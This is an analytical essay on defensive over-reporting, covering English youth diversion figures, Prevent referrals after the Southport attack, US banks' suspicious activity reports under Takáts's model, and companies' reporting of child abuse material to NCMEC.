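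In their 2025 report, the inspectors listed the number of children given informal outcomes since 2012 as "Not known" and warned that such cases risked becoming "statistically invisible". The Youth Justice Board published the first official count in June 2026, in *The use of diversionary outcomes with youth justice service involvement* (2026). It recorded about 13,500 informal outcomes in 2025, compared with 17,700 cautions and court sentences. The count excludes cases that the police handled alone, and there may be many of these, because stop and search by itself led to about 5,900 community resolutions for children in the year to March 2025. That is almost as many as the 6,000 community resolutions from all sources in the board's count.

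Even so, relabelling is unlikely to explain most of the fall since the peak. If all 13,500 informal outcomes had gone to children with no record, adding them to the 8,100 entrants would give fewer than 22,000. To reach the 88,000 of 2003/04, the police would have to be dealing informally, and alone, with another 66,000 new children a year. That is more than the number of arrests of children in the year to March 2025 (58,300), although officers can issue a community resolution without an arrest. The number of children in custody has also fallen, from 2,942 in March 2008 to an average of about 420 in 2024/25, and relabelling minor offences could not have caused that.

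An informal outcome is also much lighter than a reprimand was. It never appears automatically in the criminal record checks that employers request. But it can still widen the net, and the inspectors found police wrongly telling some children that they had to complete a programme or face prosecution. The inspectors asked the Youth Justice Board to collect the data needed to test for net-widening. The 2026 count isn't enough because it covers only one year.

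The government's worry is now closer to the opposite. The Ministry of Justice's *Cutting Youth Crime. Changing Young Lives* (2026), a policy paper setting out reforms, warns that focusing too narrowly on reducing first-time entrants creates "perverse incentives", and says that "benign neglect" is still neglect. A magistrate told the inspectors about a child who came to court for a knife offence after 22 out-of-court disposals. Some children may be missing from the figures because the police never built a case against them. The Youth Endowment Fund's *New diversion data publication* (2026) cites a Home Office analysis that linked the fall in charges over the past decade to inexperienced officers and high staff turnover.

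Police performance measures are also changing again. Since April 2026, deferred prosecution, in which the police suspend a case while the child completes agreed activities, has had its own outcome code for children. The ministry has decided to count these cases as "resolved" to encourage forces to use deferred prosecution. As in 2002, a force will be able to improve its figures by taking a mild measure against a child whose case it might otherwise have dropped. There are more safeguards this time, since the evidence must be strong enough for a charge and the child must receive a proper programme of support. But the evidence against many of the children whom the police reprimanded for petty theft in 2006 might also have been strong enough for a charge.

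## Referrals to Prevent, Britain's counter-radicalisation programme

Prevent is the part of Britain's counter-terrorism strategy that tries to stop people from becoming terrorists or supporting terrorism. A teacher, doctor or relative can refer someone who has committed no offence, so the programme selects people for what they might do. Referrals reached a record 10,293 in the year to September 2025. Much of the recent growth followed an attack in Southport by a teenager whose school had referred him three times.

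### From a teacher's worry to a Channel panel

Prevent started in 2003 and at first dealt only with Islamist terrorism. *Lessons for Prevent* (Anderson, 2025), a review for the government by the lawyer who was then interim Prevent commissioner, describes the programme's history. In 2011 ministers extended it to all forms of terrorism and to non-violent extremism. A 2015 law created the Prevent duty, which requires schools, universities, health services, councils, prisons and the police to take account, in their work, of the risk that people may be drawn into terrorism. Official guidance tells staff that making an unnecessary referral is far better than missing someone who needs support.

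A worried teacher talks to the colleague responsible for safeguarding and then sends a form to the police. An intelligence unit checks police records, and a specialist officer decides whether there is a "reasonable suspicion" of a concern relevant to Prevent, however minor. If so, the officer asks other agencies what they know. To send the case to a Channel panel, the officer must meet a higher threshold, which is reasonable grounds to believe that the person is vulnerable to being drawn into terrorism.

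Channel is Prevent's support scheme. It has roughly 200 panels, each made up of police, teachers, health staff and social services and chaired by someone from the local council. A panel that adopts a case offers a support plan, which may include mentoring, religious guidance, careers advice or mental health care. The plan needs the person's consent, or a parent's if the person is under 18. Without consent, the panel closes the case, but the police can continue to manage it with other agencies.

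Counter-terrorism police learn about everyone whom a school or hospital refers. Of those referred, a panel discusses about one in five, and about one in ten agree to receive support. The substitution test is of little use here because Prevent mostly deals with people who have not committed an offence.

### Ten years of referrals

The official figures, which start in 2015/16, showed no lasting rise for nine years. The police received 7,318 referrals in 2017/18 and 6,922 in 2023/24, the latter only slightly above the average for the period. The total then rose by 27% in 2024/25, according to the Home Office's *Individuals referred to and supported through the Prevent Programme* (2025). The Home Office's newest release, published in August 2026, covers the year to September 2025, when the police received 10,293 referrals of 9,957 people (Henrys, *Hundreds of children under 10 referred to Prevent*).

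| | 2023/24 | 2024/25 | Year to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 6,922 | 8,778 | 10,293 |
| Discussed by a Channel panel | 893 (13%) | 1,727 (20%) | 2,159 (21%) |
| Adopted as Channel cases, as published | 512 (7%) | 1,472 (17%) | 1,810 (18%) |
| Consented to support | 512 (7%) | 767 (9%) | about 1,000 (10%) |

The last two columns overlap by six months. The adoption figures are also not directly comparable, because the Home Office used to count a case as adopted when the person consented and now counts it when the panel makes its decision. The bottom row gives a fairer comparison. The share of referrals that led to someone accepting support probably rose from 7% to about 10%, not to 18%.

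According to ASIS International's *UK Extremism Intervention Program Saw Record Referrals in 2025*, 56% of referrals in the newest figures concerned people with no identified ideology, and panels adopted about 7% of these. That is roughly 400 people out of 5,800. In 2024/25 the adoption rate was 34% for extreme right-wing concerns and 26% for Islamist ones. Either schools and other services refer many people who are unsuitable for Prevent, or the police and panels are too quick to dismiss people with no ideology.

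Just over half the referrals in the year to September 2025 concerned children. Children aged 11 to 15 accounted for 36% of all referrals, those aged 16 or 17 for 13%, and those aged 10 or under for 4% (393 referrals). The Children's Commissioner for England reports that referrals of children rose from 2,918 in 2016/17 to 4,715 in 2024/25.

Autism is also much more common among people referred to Prevent than in the general population. In the newest release, 1,833 referrals (18%) concerned people with diagnosed or suspected autism, up from 14%, according to Rights & Security International's *More autistic people referred to Prevent, new Home Office statistics indicate*. Part of the increase may be due to better recording, since the police have recorded autism systematically only since May 2024. Confirmed diagnoses alone accounted for 9% of referrals in 2024/25, while the Children's Commissioner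 puts the share of school-aged children with autism at about 3%. The figures do not show whether extremists find autistic people easier to influence or whether teachers mistake an intense interest for a dangerous one.

### Three referrals before the Southport attack

On 29 July 2024 Axel Rudakubana, aged 17, killed three girls at a children's dance class in Southport, north-west England, and seriously injured eight other girls and two adults. The judge did not sentence him as a terrorist, because there was no evidence that he wanted to advance a political, religious, racial or ideological cause.

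According to Anderson, a teacher first referred Rudakubana in December 2019, when he was 13, after he had searched in class for American school shootings and admitted taking a knife to his previous school ten times. Six days later he went back to that school with a knife in his bag and hit a pupil with a hockey stick. A joint team of police and MI5 staff recommended sending the case to Channel. But the intelligence unit saw no terrorism concern, and the case officer kept the case with the police despite having noted that Rudakubana called the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing "a good thing". Two officers visited him at home in January 2020 and heard no extremist views. The police closed the case that month, and nobody recorded whether they had obtained his search history or the contents of his devices.

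The school referred him a second time in early 2021, over social media posts that mentioned Colonel Gaddafi, and a third time in April 2021, after he looked up the London Bridge attack in class. Neither referral was strong by itself. At the second referral, someone had misspelled his surname in the police database, and the supervisor could not find the earlier case. The police recognised him at the third, but an entry in the file described the referral as a possible knee-jerk reaction to advice that the school could refer him again.

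That entry suggests a drawback of a wide net. Officers who see many referrals come to nothing have reason to expect the same of the next one, and they are usually right. In 2019/20 panels adopted 127 of 3,203 referrals (4%) in the category closest to his, for people with mixed, unstable or unclear ideologies. Anderson concluded that the police should have taken the first referral further and that it was probably strong enough for Channel. But he could not say whether a panel would have adopted the case, whether the parents would have consented, or whether a mentor would have changed anything.

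Prevent failed to stop other attackers at different stages. Nobody had referred the men behind three attacks in 2017 that killed 35 people. Ali Harbi Ali, who murdered the MP Sir David Amess in 2021, had reached Channel seven years earlier after his school referred him, but he concealed his beliefs at his first meeting with a mentor and had no further meetings. The man who bombed a train at Parsons Green in 2017 was a Channel case at the time. More referrals might have helped with the attackers nobody had referred, but they would not have prevented the mistakes in Ali's case or Rudakubana's. They could make such mistakes more likely if each officer has more cases to handle.

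### How the missed attack changed referrals

Referrals in August 2024, just after the attack, were 66% higher than in August 2023, but the effect had faded by November and December. In January 2025 Rudakubana pleaded guilty, and the press reported that the police had turned him away from Prevent three times. Between January and March the police received 3,287 referrals, 82% more than in the same months of 2024. That quarter accounts for about 80% of the year's increase. People seem to have reacted more to the news that he had been turned away than to the killings themselves, although Anderson notes that *Adolescence*, a television drama about a boy who kills a classmate, may also have contributed that March.

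Police officers in several regions told Anderson about "better safe than sorry" referrals, some of them below any reasonable threshold. This is defensive reporting, in which people report doubtful cases mainly to avoid blame for missing a real one. Teachers rarely suffer for referring a harmless pupil, but they may have to explain to a public inquiry why they didn't refer one who later killed someone.

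The share of referrals that reached a panel rose slightly, from 21% in October to December 2024 to 22% in January to March 2025, and the share that led to consent was 9.6% in both quarters. If most of the extra referrals had been defensive, the share reaching a panel would probably have fallen. The extra referrals may have been as serious as the earlier ones, but the police and the panels had also read about Southport and may have lowered their own thresholds. The police had started using a new assessment tool in September 2024, and in March 2025 the Home Office told them that cases of "fascination with extreme violence or mass casualty attacks" should normally pass the first screening. Referrals of that kind rose from 82 to 279 between the two quarters. The published figures cannot separate these explanations.

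In July 2025 Anderson could not tell whether the rise was a spike or a lasting change. There were about 5,070 referrals from April to September 2025, 43% more than in the same months of 2024, based on subtracting the earlier quarters from the newest annual total. Referrals had fallen from their peak but were still above their old level. The Home Office acknowledges in its *Prevent Programme Factsheet* (2026) that the increase has put pressure on the system.

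### People fixated on violence who have no ideology

Officials had disagreed for years about whether people like Rudakubana belonged in Prevent. In June 2019 the Home Office and counter-terrorism police asked panels to consider people with confused ideologies, and to treat an obsessive interest in massacres as a possible warning sign. This request was arguably function creep as well as net-widening, because it moved a counter-terrorism programme towards preventing mass violence in general.

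William Shawcross, who reviewed Prevent for the government in 2023, wanted to narrow it. He argued that many referrals were of "doubtful relevance" to counter-terrorism and that each should have an identifiable ideological element. Later figures partly support his view. In June 2024, 63% of people in custody for terrorism-related offences were Islamists, but only 13% of referrals in 2023/24 concerned Islamism. The government accepted his recommendations, but Anderson found that practice had hardly changed. Many staff told him they were confused about how much ideology mattered.

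Anderson recommended that Prevent stay open to people who are fascinated with extreme violence, mainly because nobody can reliably tell an ideology from a fascination when a referral arrives, and sometimes not even at a trial. Counter-terrorism police feared that a broader remit would overload them and make real terrorists harder to spot. Anderson objected to a proposal for a separate scheme below Prevent, saying officials would then have to argue about which scheme each person belonged in.

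For the longer term he favoured a "big front door", where local safeguarding teams would receive every referral and pass on to Prevent only the people who needed it. Fewer children would then come to the attention of counter-terrorism police, although the total number supervised by some agency might not fall.

The public inquiry into the attack reached a similar conclusion. Its chair, Sir Adrian Fulford, found that the murders "could and should have been prevented" and that no organisation had taken ownership of the risk, according to Social Care Today's *Inquiry finds council and agencies failed Southport victims* (2026). The UK government (2026) agreed with all 67 recommendations from the inquiry's first phase and, in the Home Office's *Letter from Home Secretary to Timothy Jacques Response to Lessons for Prevent* (2026), accepted all of Anderson's recommendations.

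The inquiry is still considering, in its second phase, who should take charge of people who are fixated on violence but have no ideology. Meanwhile, the Home Secretary told MPs that some councils are testing a new approach to people who fall below Prevent's threshold but may be dangerous (Parallel Parliament, *Southport Inquiry Debate*, 2026). If this becomes a permanent service alongside Prevent, it will be a different net in Cohen's sense.

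Witnesses have since proposed different changes. *'Expanded' prevent system needed, says DfE boss* (Lucas, 2026) reports that a senior education official told the inquiry Prevent was "not working" for schools and needed to expand. *Southport inquiry hears call for clearer council guidance* (Merrick, 2026) reports that the inquiry had heard a week earlier that councils needed guidance so that they would not have to decide whether a violent person was a potential terrorist. The Children's Commissioner wants local child protection teams to assess every child who might commit violence, with counter-terrorism police joining in where necessary.

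### Early help or misdirected suspicion

Human rights groups argue that the Prevent duty discourages pupils and students from saying what they think, damages trust in teachers and doctors, and affects Muslims most. In 2017 a United Nations expert said that Prevent was having the opposite of its intended effect because it stigmatised parts of the population. Anderson heard that Muslim-majority schools rarely make referrals, and he found that people referred over Islamist concerns were less likely than others to accept support. Critics could take this as a sign that Prevent has lost Muslims' trust, whereas Shawcross blamed disinformation spread by its opponents.

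Prevent's effect on speech is hard to measure. English universities approved 42,440 events and external speakers in 2023/24 and imposed Prevent-related conditions on about 30. Formal restrictions are rare, but nobody can count the students who decided not to invite a speaker or ask a question.

The evidence of misdirected referrals is better. The Children's Commissioner found that at least 65% of the children whom schools and colleges referred in 2024/25 ended up back with education services, and that 93% of these cases never reached a panel. Some staff use Prevent because they cannot get help elsewhere. The child may then be referred back to the school, and the police keep a record of the referral.

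Defenders reply that a referral offers help before anyone commits a crime. It does not create a criminal record, and the police direct many of the people they screen out to other services. The Home Office says that Prevent has supported more than 6,000 people since 2015. Anderson met people who believed that a mentor had turned them away from violence, and he considered it "beyond dispute" that Channel can work for some. He also pointed out that, with no comparison group, nobody can say how many would have gone on to terrorism without that support.

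Channel's official success rate appears to include many people who did not consent to its support. Of the 1,123 Channel cases from 2024/25 that had closed, the Home Office counted 949 (85%) as ending with no further radicalisation concerns. But 616 people whose cases panels adopted that year did not consent to support, and panels are supposed to close such cases. Only 174 closed cases counted as withdrawals, so if panels followed the rule, at least 442 of the 949 successes were people who had not consented. Some of them probably never needed support, since panels adopt some cases only to assess them further.

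### What limits the programme

Police screening is the strongest limit on what happens to people after a referral, since about four in five never reach a panel. The police dropped Rudakubana's case at this step. The need for consent limits Channel further. Of the people whose decision the police recorded in 2024/25, 45% refused consent or otherwise did not give it. But neither screening nor withholding consent keeps a person out of police records.

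The police normally keep a referral for six years after closing it, even if they took no action. Shawcross proposed keeping no-action referrals for three years, but the Home Office and the police decided that the risks outweighed the benefits. If referrals stayed at their current level, the police would eventually hold about 62,000 at a time, including some 49,000 that never reached a panel. Employers do not see these records in background checks, though the police can share them with MI5 when national security requires it.

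In at least one case, *R (II) v Commissioner of the Metropolitan Police* (2020), the High Court found that the police could no longer justify keeping a person's data. The court cited a senior officer's argument that radicalisation is gradual and that a single snapshot rarely gives the full picture. The ruling depended on the facts of the case and left the six-year rule in place.

People who object to a referral have had little help from the complaints system. A new unit received 55 complaints in its first year and thought about half were worth investigating. It cannot impose penalties or make a school or police force cooperate, and by July 2025 it had not formally ruled on any complaint.

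## Banks' reports of suspicious customers

An American bank that fails to report a money launderer risks a fine of millions of dollars, much as a British teacher who fails to refer a dangerous pupil to Prevent risks blame. A bank that reports an honest customer has little to fear. The economist Előd Takáts argued that penalties for missed crimes can therefore lead banks to report so much that the reports stop being useful, though the evidence for this is mixed.

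### How the reports work

Under rules dating from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, American banks must report any cash transaction above $10,000. Launderers get round this by splitting large deposits into smaller ones, as Takáts (2006) explains in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*. In 1996 the government therefore added the suspicious activity report, which a bank files on activity it considers suspicious. Officials deliberately left "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not learn exactly what to avoid. Banks send the reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, which makes them available to law enforcement agencies.

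The duty generally applies to suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, and in some circumstances to those of $2,000. In the Office of Senator Kennedy's *Kennedy, Tim Scott introduce bill to cut red tape* (2025), the sponsors of a bill to raise the reporting thresholds complain that Congress has not updated them for more than 50 years. That fits the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions, which would be roughly $80,000 if it had kept pace with inflation since 1970. But the suspicious activity report dates only from 1996, and prices have roughly doubled since then. Its $5,000 threshold now covers payments that would have been worth about $2,500 in 1996, so inflation has extended the duty to slightly smaller payments in real terms each year, without anyone deciding to extend it.

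Inflation explains only a small part of the number of suspicious activity reports, though, which depends much more on what banks consider suspicious. A 2020 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programmes for Congress, cites a FinCEN analysis which found that doubling both thresholds would have reduced cash reports in 2018 by 65% but suspicious activity reports by only 21%.

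The duty to file has also spread from banks to other businesses, including casinos and money transmitters. FinCEN (2026) lists eleven kinds of institution that must have an anti-money-laundering programme, from mutual funds to dealers in precious metals. In 2025 Congress decided to treat issuers of stablecoins, which are digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar, as financial institutions under the same law.

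Federal law protects banks from lawsuits by the customers they report, and forbids banks from telling customers about the reports. A bank that files a mistaken report therefore loses little more than the time spent writing it, which FinCEN once estimated at between half an hour and three hours. One bank mistakenly reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate, for money laundering.

### Why higher fines can make reports less useful

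In Takáts's model, which Takáts published in a journal in 2011, a payment is either laundering or legitimate, and the bank can never be sure which. If the bank pays the cost of checking, it receives a signal that is right with probability δ. If a share α of all payments are laundering, the chance that a particular payment is laundering is

after a suspicious signal: αδ / [αδ + (1 − α)(1 − δ)]

after a reassuring signal: α(1 − δ) / [α(1 − δ) + (1 − α)δ]

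The authorities do not see the signal. They see only whether the bank filed a report, and they use this to decide how thoroughly to investigate. If they discover laundering in a payment that the bank did not report, they fine the bank. They never fine it for reporting a legitimate payment. A bank that has checked a payment will therefore report it if

chance of laundering × chance that the authorities investigate an unreported payment × fine > cost of a report

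Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments, of which 100 are laundering, and its test for suspicious payments is right 90% of the time. The test will mark 90 laundering payments and 990 legitimate ones as suspicious. The other 8,920 will look harmless, although 10 of them are laundering. Each report costs the bank $50. Investigators can examine 600 payments, and they always find out whether a payment they examine is laundering. If the bank reports only the 1,080 suspicious payments, investigators examine 540 of those and 60 of the unreported ones. If they examined only reported payments, they would never catch the bank failing to report one.

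The chance that a harmless-looking payment is laundering and that investigators examine it is about one in 133,000. If the fine is $1 million, the bank's expected penalty for not reporting the payment is about $7.50, which is less than the $50 cost of reporting, so the bank doesn't report it. If the fine is $10 million, the expected penalty is about $75, so the bank reports this payment and, by the same reasoning, all the others.

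| | Fine of $1 million | Fine of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Payments reported | 1,080 | 10,000 |
| Laundering among the reported payments | 90 | 100 |
| Precision of the reports | 8.3% | 1% |
| Laundering that 600 investigations uncover | 45 | 6 |

With the higher fine, the bank files nine times as many reports, but investigators catch 39 fewer launderers. They catch no more than if the bank had reported nothing, because they are again choosing 600 payments at random.

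Fines can also be too low. If checking a payment costs the bank $5, a fine below about $170,000 gives it no reason to check. In this example, any fine between that amount and about $6.6 million leads the bank to report only suspicious payments. Even then, 10 launderers go unreported, and investigators will probably miss all of them.

Takáts's main remedy is to keep fines moderate. He also proposes charging banks a fee for each report and giving those with a good reporting record periods without fines. With the $10 million fine, a $50 fee would raise the cost of a report to $100, so the bank would stop reporting payments that look harmless. It would still report suspicious ones, because the expected penalty for not reporting one is about $5,600. Each unnecessary report makes the others less informative, and the fee would charge the bank for some of that harm. Regulators could return the money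 to the industry as a whole.

Takáts also argues that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the authorities will investigate more, which already makes the bank more likely to get caught. He warns that technology can cause over-reporting by making reports cheaper. If software cut the cost of a report from $50 to $5, the bank in the example would report everything even with the $1 million fine. Cheaper reporting may therefore also affect technology companies' reports of child abuse material and OpenAI's referrals to the police.

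The model's most questionable assumption is that the authorities learn nothing from a report except that the bank filed it. Real reports also describe what the bank noticed. If investigators can quickly tell a strong report from a weak one, the weak ones do much less damage.

### What happened to reports and prosecutions

American data from the model's early years fit it fairly well. FinCEN's fines for failing to file reports rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks and other deposit-taking institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000, and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Federal prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005 FinCEN complained that banks increasingly thought they could avoid trouble by filing more reports, "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified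 is suspicious".

The number of reports from all types of business grew by about 121,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. About 63% of that growth came from outside the banks, largely because the government had extended the reporting duty to casinos, money transmitters and others. Defensive reporting can't explain that part of the increase, because these businesses were now required to file.

The prosecution figures are weaker evidence. Takáts counted only cases in which money laundering was the most serious offence, so the figures leave out cases where a report helped to convict a drug dealer of a more serious crime. The decline in prosecutions also began before the Patriot Act of 2001. Takáts associates the Act with the steepest rise in fines, although fines had been increasing since the mid-1990s. Federal investigators may have had other priorities after the attacks of 11 September 2001.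 FinCEN's comments in 2005 are more convincing evidence of the banks' motives, but they do not show how many reports were defensive.

Italian evidence suggests the opposite. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared how banks' reporting changed after official inspections with how it changed at other banks over the same period. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with some kind of action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

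This result does not necessarily contradict Takáts. In his model, pressure improves reporting if banks were doing too little and harms it only beyond a certain point. The Italian banks may have been below that point. Inspectors can also examine how a bank made its decisions, whereas the authorities in the model punish only missed cases. This distinction also matters in the United States, where regulators examine banks frequently. According to Reg Report's *Smaller banks pay more for BSA compliance, report finds* (2020), GAO found that regulators cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for violations each year from 2015 to 2018, though few of the violations involved weaknesses serious enough to require formal action.

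### How much investigators use the reports

The United States has no good national figure for the share of reports that help an investigation, which would be the obvious measure of their value. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies largely do not record when they use the reports or whether the reports affect a case. An earlier GAO audit, *Bank Secrecy Act*, found that FinCEN and the agencies gave banks some feedback, but not regularly or broadly. Banks therefore have little idea which of their reports were useful. This makes it hard for them to become more selective, and they know that filing is safe.

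GAO also surveyed criminal investigators for its 2020 audit and estimated how often they used the reports. This kind of survey can show that the database is useful to the people who search it, but not what share of the reports anyone reads, because an investigator could search it every day and use only a tiny fraction of them.

Access to the reports is also uneven. More than 85% of federal law enforcement offices had direct access to FinCEN's database, compared with 54% of state offices and 1% of local agencies, according to GAO figures in American Banker's *Law enforcement needs better access to BSA reports, watchdog says*. Some reports may therefore go unused because the people who could use them cannot easily search for them.

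Investigators reply that a report nobody uses today may help a later investigation. For example, a detective investigating a fraud may search for a suspect's name and find a five-year-old report that reveals a second bank account. Counting only the reports that prompted an immediate inquiry would miss such uses.

The reply is a good one because it challenges how Takáts measures the harm from extra reports. Unnecessary reports slow investigators who read through them to find new suspects, but even a million reports on other people hardly slow a search for the name of someone already under suspicion. Investigators probably do both, so over-reporting does some damage, but less than the model implies.

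The reply would justify reporting everyone, since almost any payment might turn out to matter one day. British police have made a similar argument for keeping Prevent referrals that led nowhere. An old report can also mislead a detective, who may take it as confirming suspicions about an innocent person when the bank filed it only to be safe.

### What customers can find out

Banks must keep the existence of a suspicious activity report secret, so the customer cannot appeal against it. The *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued by FinCEN and the banking regulators, gives three reasons for the secrecy: disclosure could alert suspects, discourage banks from reporting, and endanger the people who file reports. These reasons are serious when the customer is a criminal, but secrecy also prevents honest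 customers from correcting a mistake.

A customer who is reported can lose their bank account. Suppose a café owner deposits about $9,000 in cash each week because that is what the café takes in. The bank reports the deposits as a possible attempt to stay below $10,000, and later closes the account. The owner may be able to show where the money came from, but cannot find out whether the bank filed a report, let alone contest it. Closing the account may also suit the bank, which then has no more activity to watch or report.

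It is hard to know how often banks report a customer and then close the account, because banks also close accounts for other reasons and the customer cannot tell whether a report came first.

Some of the banks' silence has been unnecessary. The joint statement, issued in September 2026, explains that banks may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of a suspicious transaction, ask where the money came from, and say that they are closing an account because of suspected fraud or other suspicious activity. They may do so even if the customer could guess that the bank had filed a report. According to Subject to Inquiry's *Talk to Your Customers* (2026), this is probably more than some banks had thought was allowed.

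The café owner might now get a chance to explain the deposits before the bank decides what to do. But the statement did not change the law. It allows but does not require banks to give an explanation, and it gives customers no right of appeal.

### Attempts to limit reporting

In October 2025 FinCEN (2025) and the banking regulators issued guidance that clarified banks' existing duties, without changing them, to help banks concentrate on reports valuable to law enforcement. Orrick's *FinCEN Issues FAQs Clarifying SAR Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that banks need not report a transaction merely because it is close to the $10,000 cash threshold. They must report only if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect unlawful activity. The size of the café owner's deposits would not by itself require a report.

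In 2012 FinCEN allowed banks to combine continuing suspicious activity into one report every 90 days instead of reporting each new event separately. According to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*, this was originally a form of relief, but over time banks came to think regulators expected regular reviews. That belief probably encouraged the reporting that the measure was meant to reduce. The 2025 guidance also says that regulators do not generally expect these reviews.

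Banks also no longer have to document why they decided against filing a report, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*, and a short statement will usually do if they choose to. This fits Takáts's argument. If justifying a decision not to file takes as long as filing, the bank saves no time by not filing. Making it less work not to file has much the same effect as charging a fee for reports. However, many banks may continue to document these decisions because an examiner could still ask about them.

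Regulators have also proposed to be more tolerant of small failures, which comes closest to Takáts's main remedy. In April 2026 FinCEN proposed a broad reform of banks' anti-money-laundering programmes and how regulators supervise them. The reform was still a proposal in late October, according to *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026). In July the Federal Reserve proposed that only a "significant or systemic" failure should lead to enforcement action or a formal demand for improvement. MoFo's *Monthly Deposits* (2026) reports that one governor, Michael Barr, voted against the plan because of its potential "unknown effects" on supervision.

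A bank that fears punishment for missing a single launderer has a strong reason to report everyone, and the proposal would weaken that reason. But Barr's caution is reasonable, because some banks may stop looking carefully if regulators become too tolerant, and nobody knows how much tolerance is too much.

Congress has concentrated on the reporting thresholds. The Senate's STREAMLINE Act would raise the thresholds for suspicious activity reports from $5,000 to $10,000 and from $2,000 to $3,000, according to the bill's text. It would also raise the threshold for reporting cash transactions to $30,000, according to McGuireWoods' *Reducing BSA Compliance Obligations* (2025). A similar House bill, *H.R. 1799* (2025), passed its committee in January 2026 by 30 votes to 24, according to ICBA (2026), a trade group for community banks. Neither bill has become law. The Treasury could act without Congress.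 In September 2026 its secretary, Scott Bessent, said that it was considering higher thresholds and might take into account how long a bank had known a customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

Raising the main threshold to $10,000 would roughly restore its 1996 value in real terms. Judging by FinCEN's estimate for 2018, it would remove about a fifth of suspicious activity reports, mostly on people moving fairly small sums. Banks would still have the same reasons to report larger payments defensively. The change could also remove useful reports, since terrorist financing and fraud against individuals often involve small amounts.

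Officials have also stopped or delayed some expansions. In November 2026 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a plan to lower the threshold for keeping records of some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250 (EconoTimes, *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*, 2026). FinCEN has postponed the start of investment advisers' duty to file suspicious activity reports from January 2026 to January 2028. If that duty takes effect, another group of firms will have to monitor its customers, even if banks report less.

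## Scanning for child sexual abuse material, from email to chatbots

American technology companies have a duty much like the banks'. If they learn that a customer has uploaded child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning sexual images or videos of children, they must report it, and they risk a large fine if they knowingly fail to. Unlike banks, they don't have to look for it, but most of the big ones do. Their software scans email attachments, cloud storage, messages and now chatbot conversations. Companies first looked for copies of already identified images. They now also look for images that nobody has examined before, and for conversations in which an adult may be grooming a child. The software makes more mistakes with new images than with known ones, and probably even more with conversations.

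### Known images, new images and conversations

The oldest method is hash matching. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. An analyst confirms that an image shows abuse and adds its hash to a list, and companies check the hash of each upload against the list. The main American list belongs to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, its analysts review an image at least three times before adding it, and by the end of 2025 NCMEC was sharing 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies. An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so companies also use "perceptual" hashes, which stay nearly the same when someone crops or compresses a picture.

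Hany Farid, a computer scientist who helped develop the best-known perceptual hash, PhotoDNA, has put the rate of false matches at about one in 50 billion. At that rate, a service that checked a billion harmless images a day would get a false match about once every 50 days. But a correct match shows only that the file is a known image, and doesn't distinguish a child abuser from someone who forwarded the picture in outrage.

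Hash matching cannot find new photographs, so companies use a classifier for those. It scores how likely each image is to show abuse, and the company chooses the score at which an image is flagged. The classifier has to determine whether the person is under 18 and whether the image is sexual, and a picture taken in the bath or for a doctor can look much like abuse. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that some classifiers learn from real abuse images, while others rely on indirect signs. The second kind can miss abuse in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. Companies that buy a classifier usually cannot find out which kind it is. If a classifier wrongly flagged one harmless image in 10,000, the service in the example would get 100,000 false flags a day.

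Grooming is the hardest task for text classifiers, because there may be no single criminal message. The software looks for patterns such as questions about when a child's parents are out, or requests to keep a secret. It has to infer both people's ages and what one of them wants from the other. Two 15-year-olds who are flirting, or two adults writing fiction together, may use the same words. Human reviewers are also more likely to disagree about a conversation than about a picture, which makes the software's error rate harder to measure.

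### A duty to report but not to search

Federal law requires American companies to report apparent CSAM to the CyberTipline, which NCMEC has run since 1998. The same law says they do not have to monitor their users, partly for constitutional reasons. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, and a company that searched because Congress ordered it to might count as the government's agent. Courts could then exclude the evidence it found.

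In 2024 Congress passed the REPORT Act, which extended the duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement. Enticement means communicating with a child in order to commit a sexual offence. The Act also raised the maximum fine for a large company's first failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), the Act increased trafficking reports from online platforms from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. Reports of enticement reached 1.4 million in 2025, 156% more than the year before.

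NCMEC regards the trafficking figures as a more realistic picture of a crime that companies used to leave unreported. It is probably largely right, since trafficking can hardly have grown twelvefold in two years. But the larger fines also give companies a reason to report defensively, as with the banks. Distinguishing better reporting from defensive reporting would require knowing how many reports led the police to a child in danger before and after the change.

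The total number of reports, by contrast, has fallen since 2023. The CyberTipline received 36.2 million in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, though Fight the New Drug, a campaign group, notes that NCMEC had started letting companies bundle reports of the same viral content. In 2025 there were 21.3 million reports, more than 99% of them from companies.

### Why the police struggle to sort the reports

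In April 2024 the Stanford Internet Observatory published a study of the CyberTipline based on interviews with police officers, company staff and NCMEC employees. It found that officers had more reports than they could investigate and no good way to decide which to investigate first. Reports on two men who had each uploaded one image might look the same, even if one had done nothing else and the other was abusing a child at home. By the estimates the researchers collected, only about 5% to 8% of reports in the United States led to an arrest.

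According to the study, the problem had several causes. Many companies left out basic details from their reports or did not say whether an employee had looked at the file. NCMEC had trouble keeping engineers, who could earn more elsewhere, and was slow to improve its software for linking related reports. Officers also lost time on images that people had shared as jokes.

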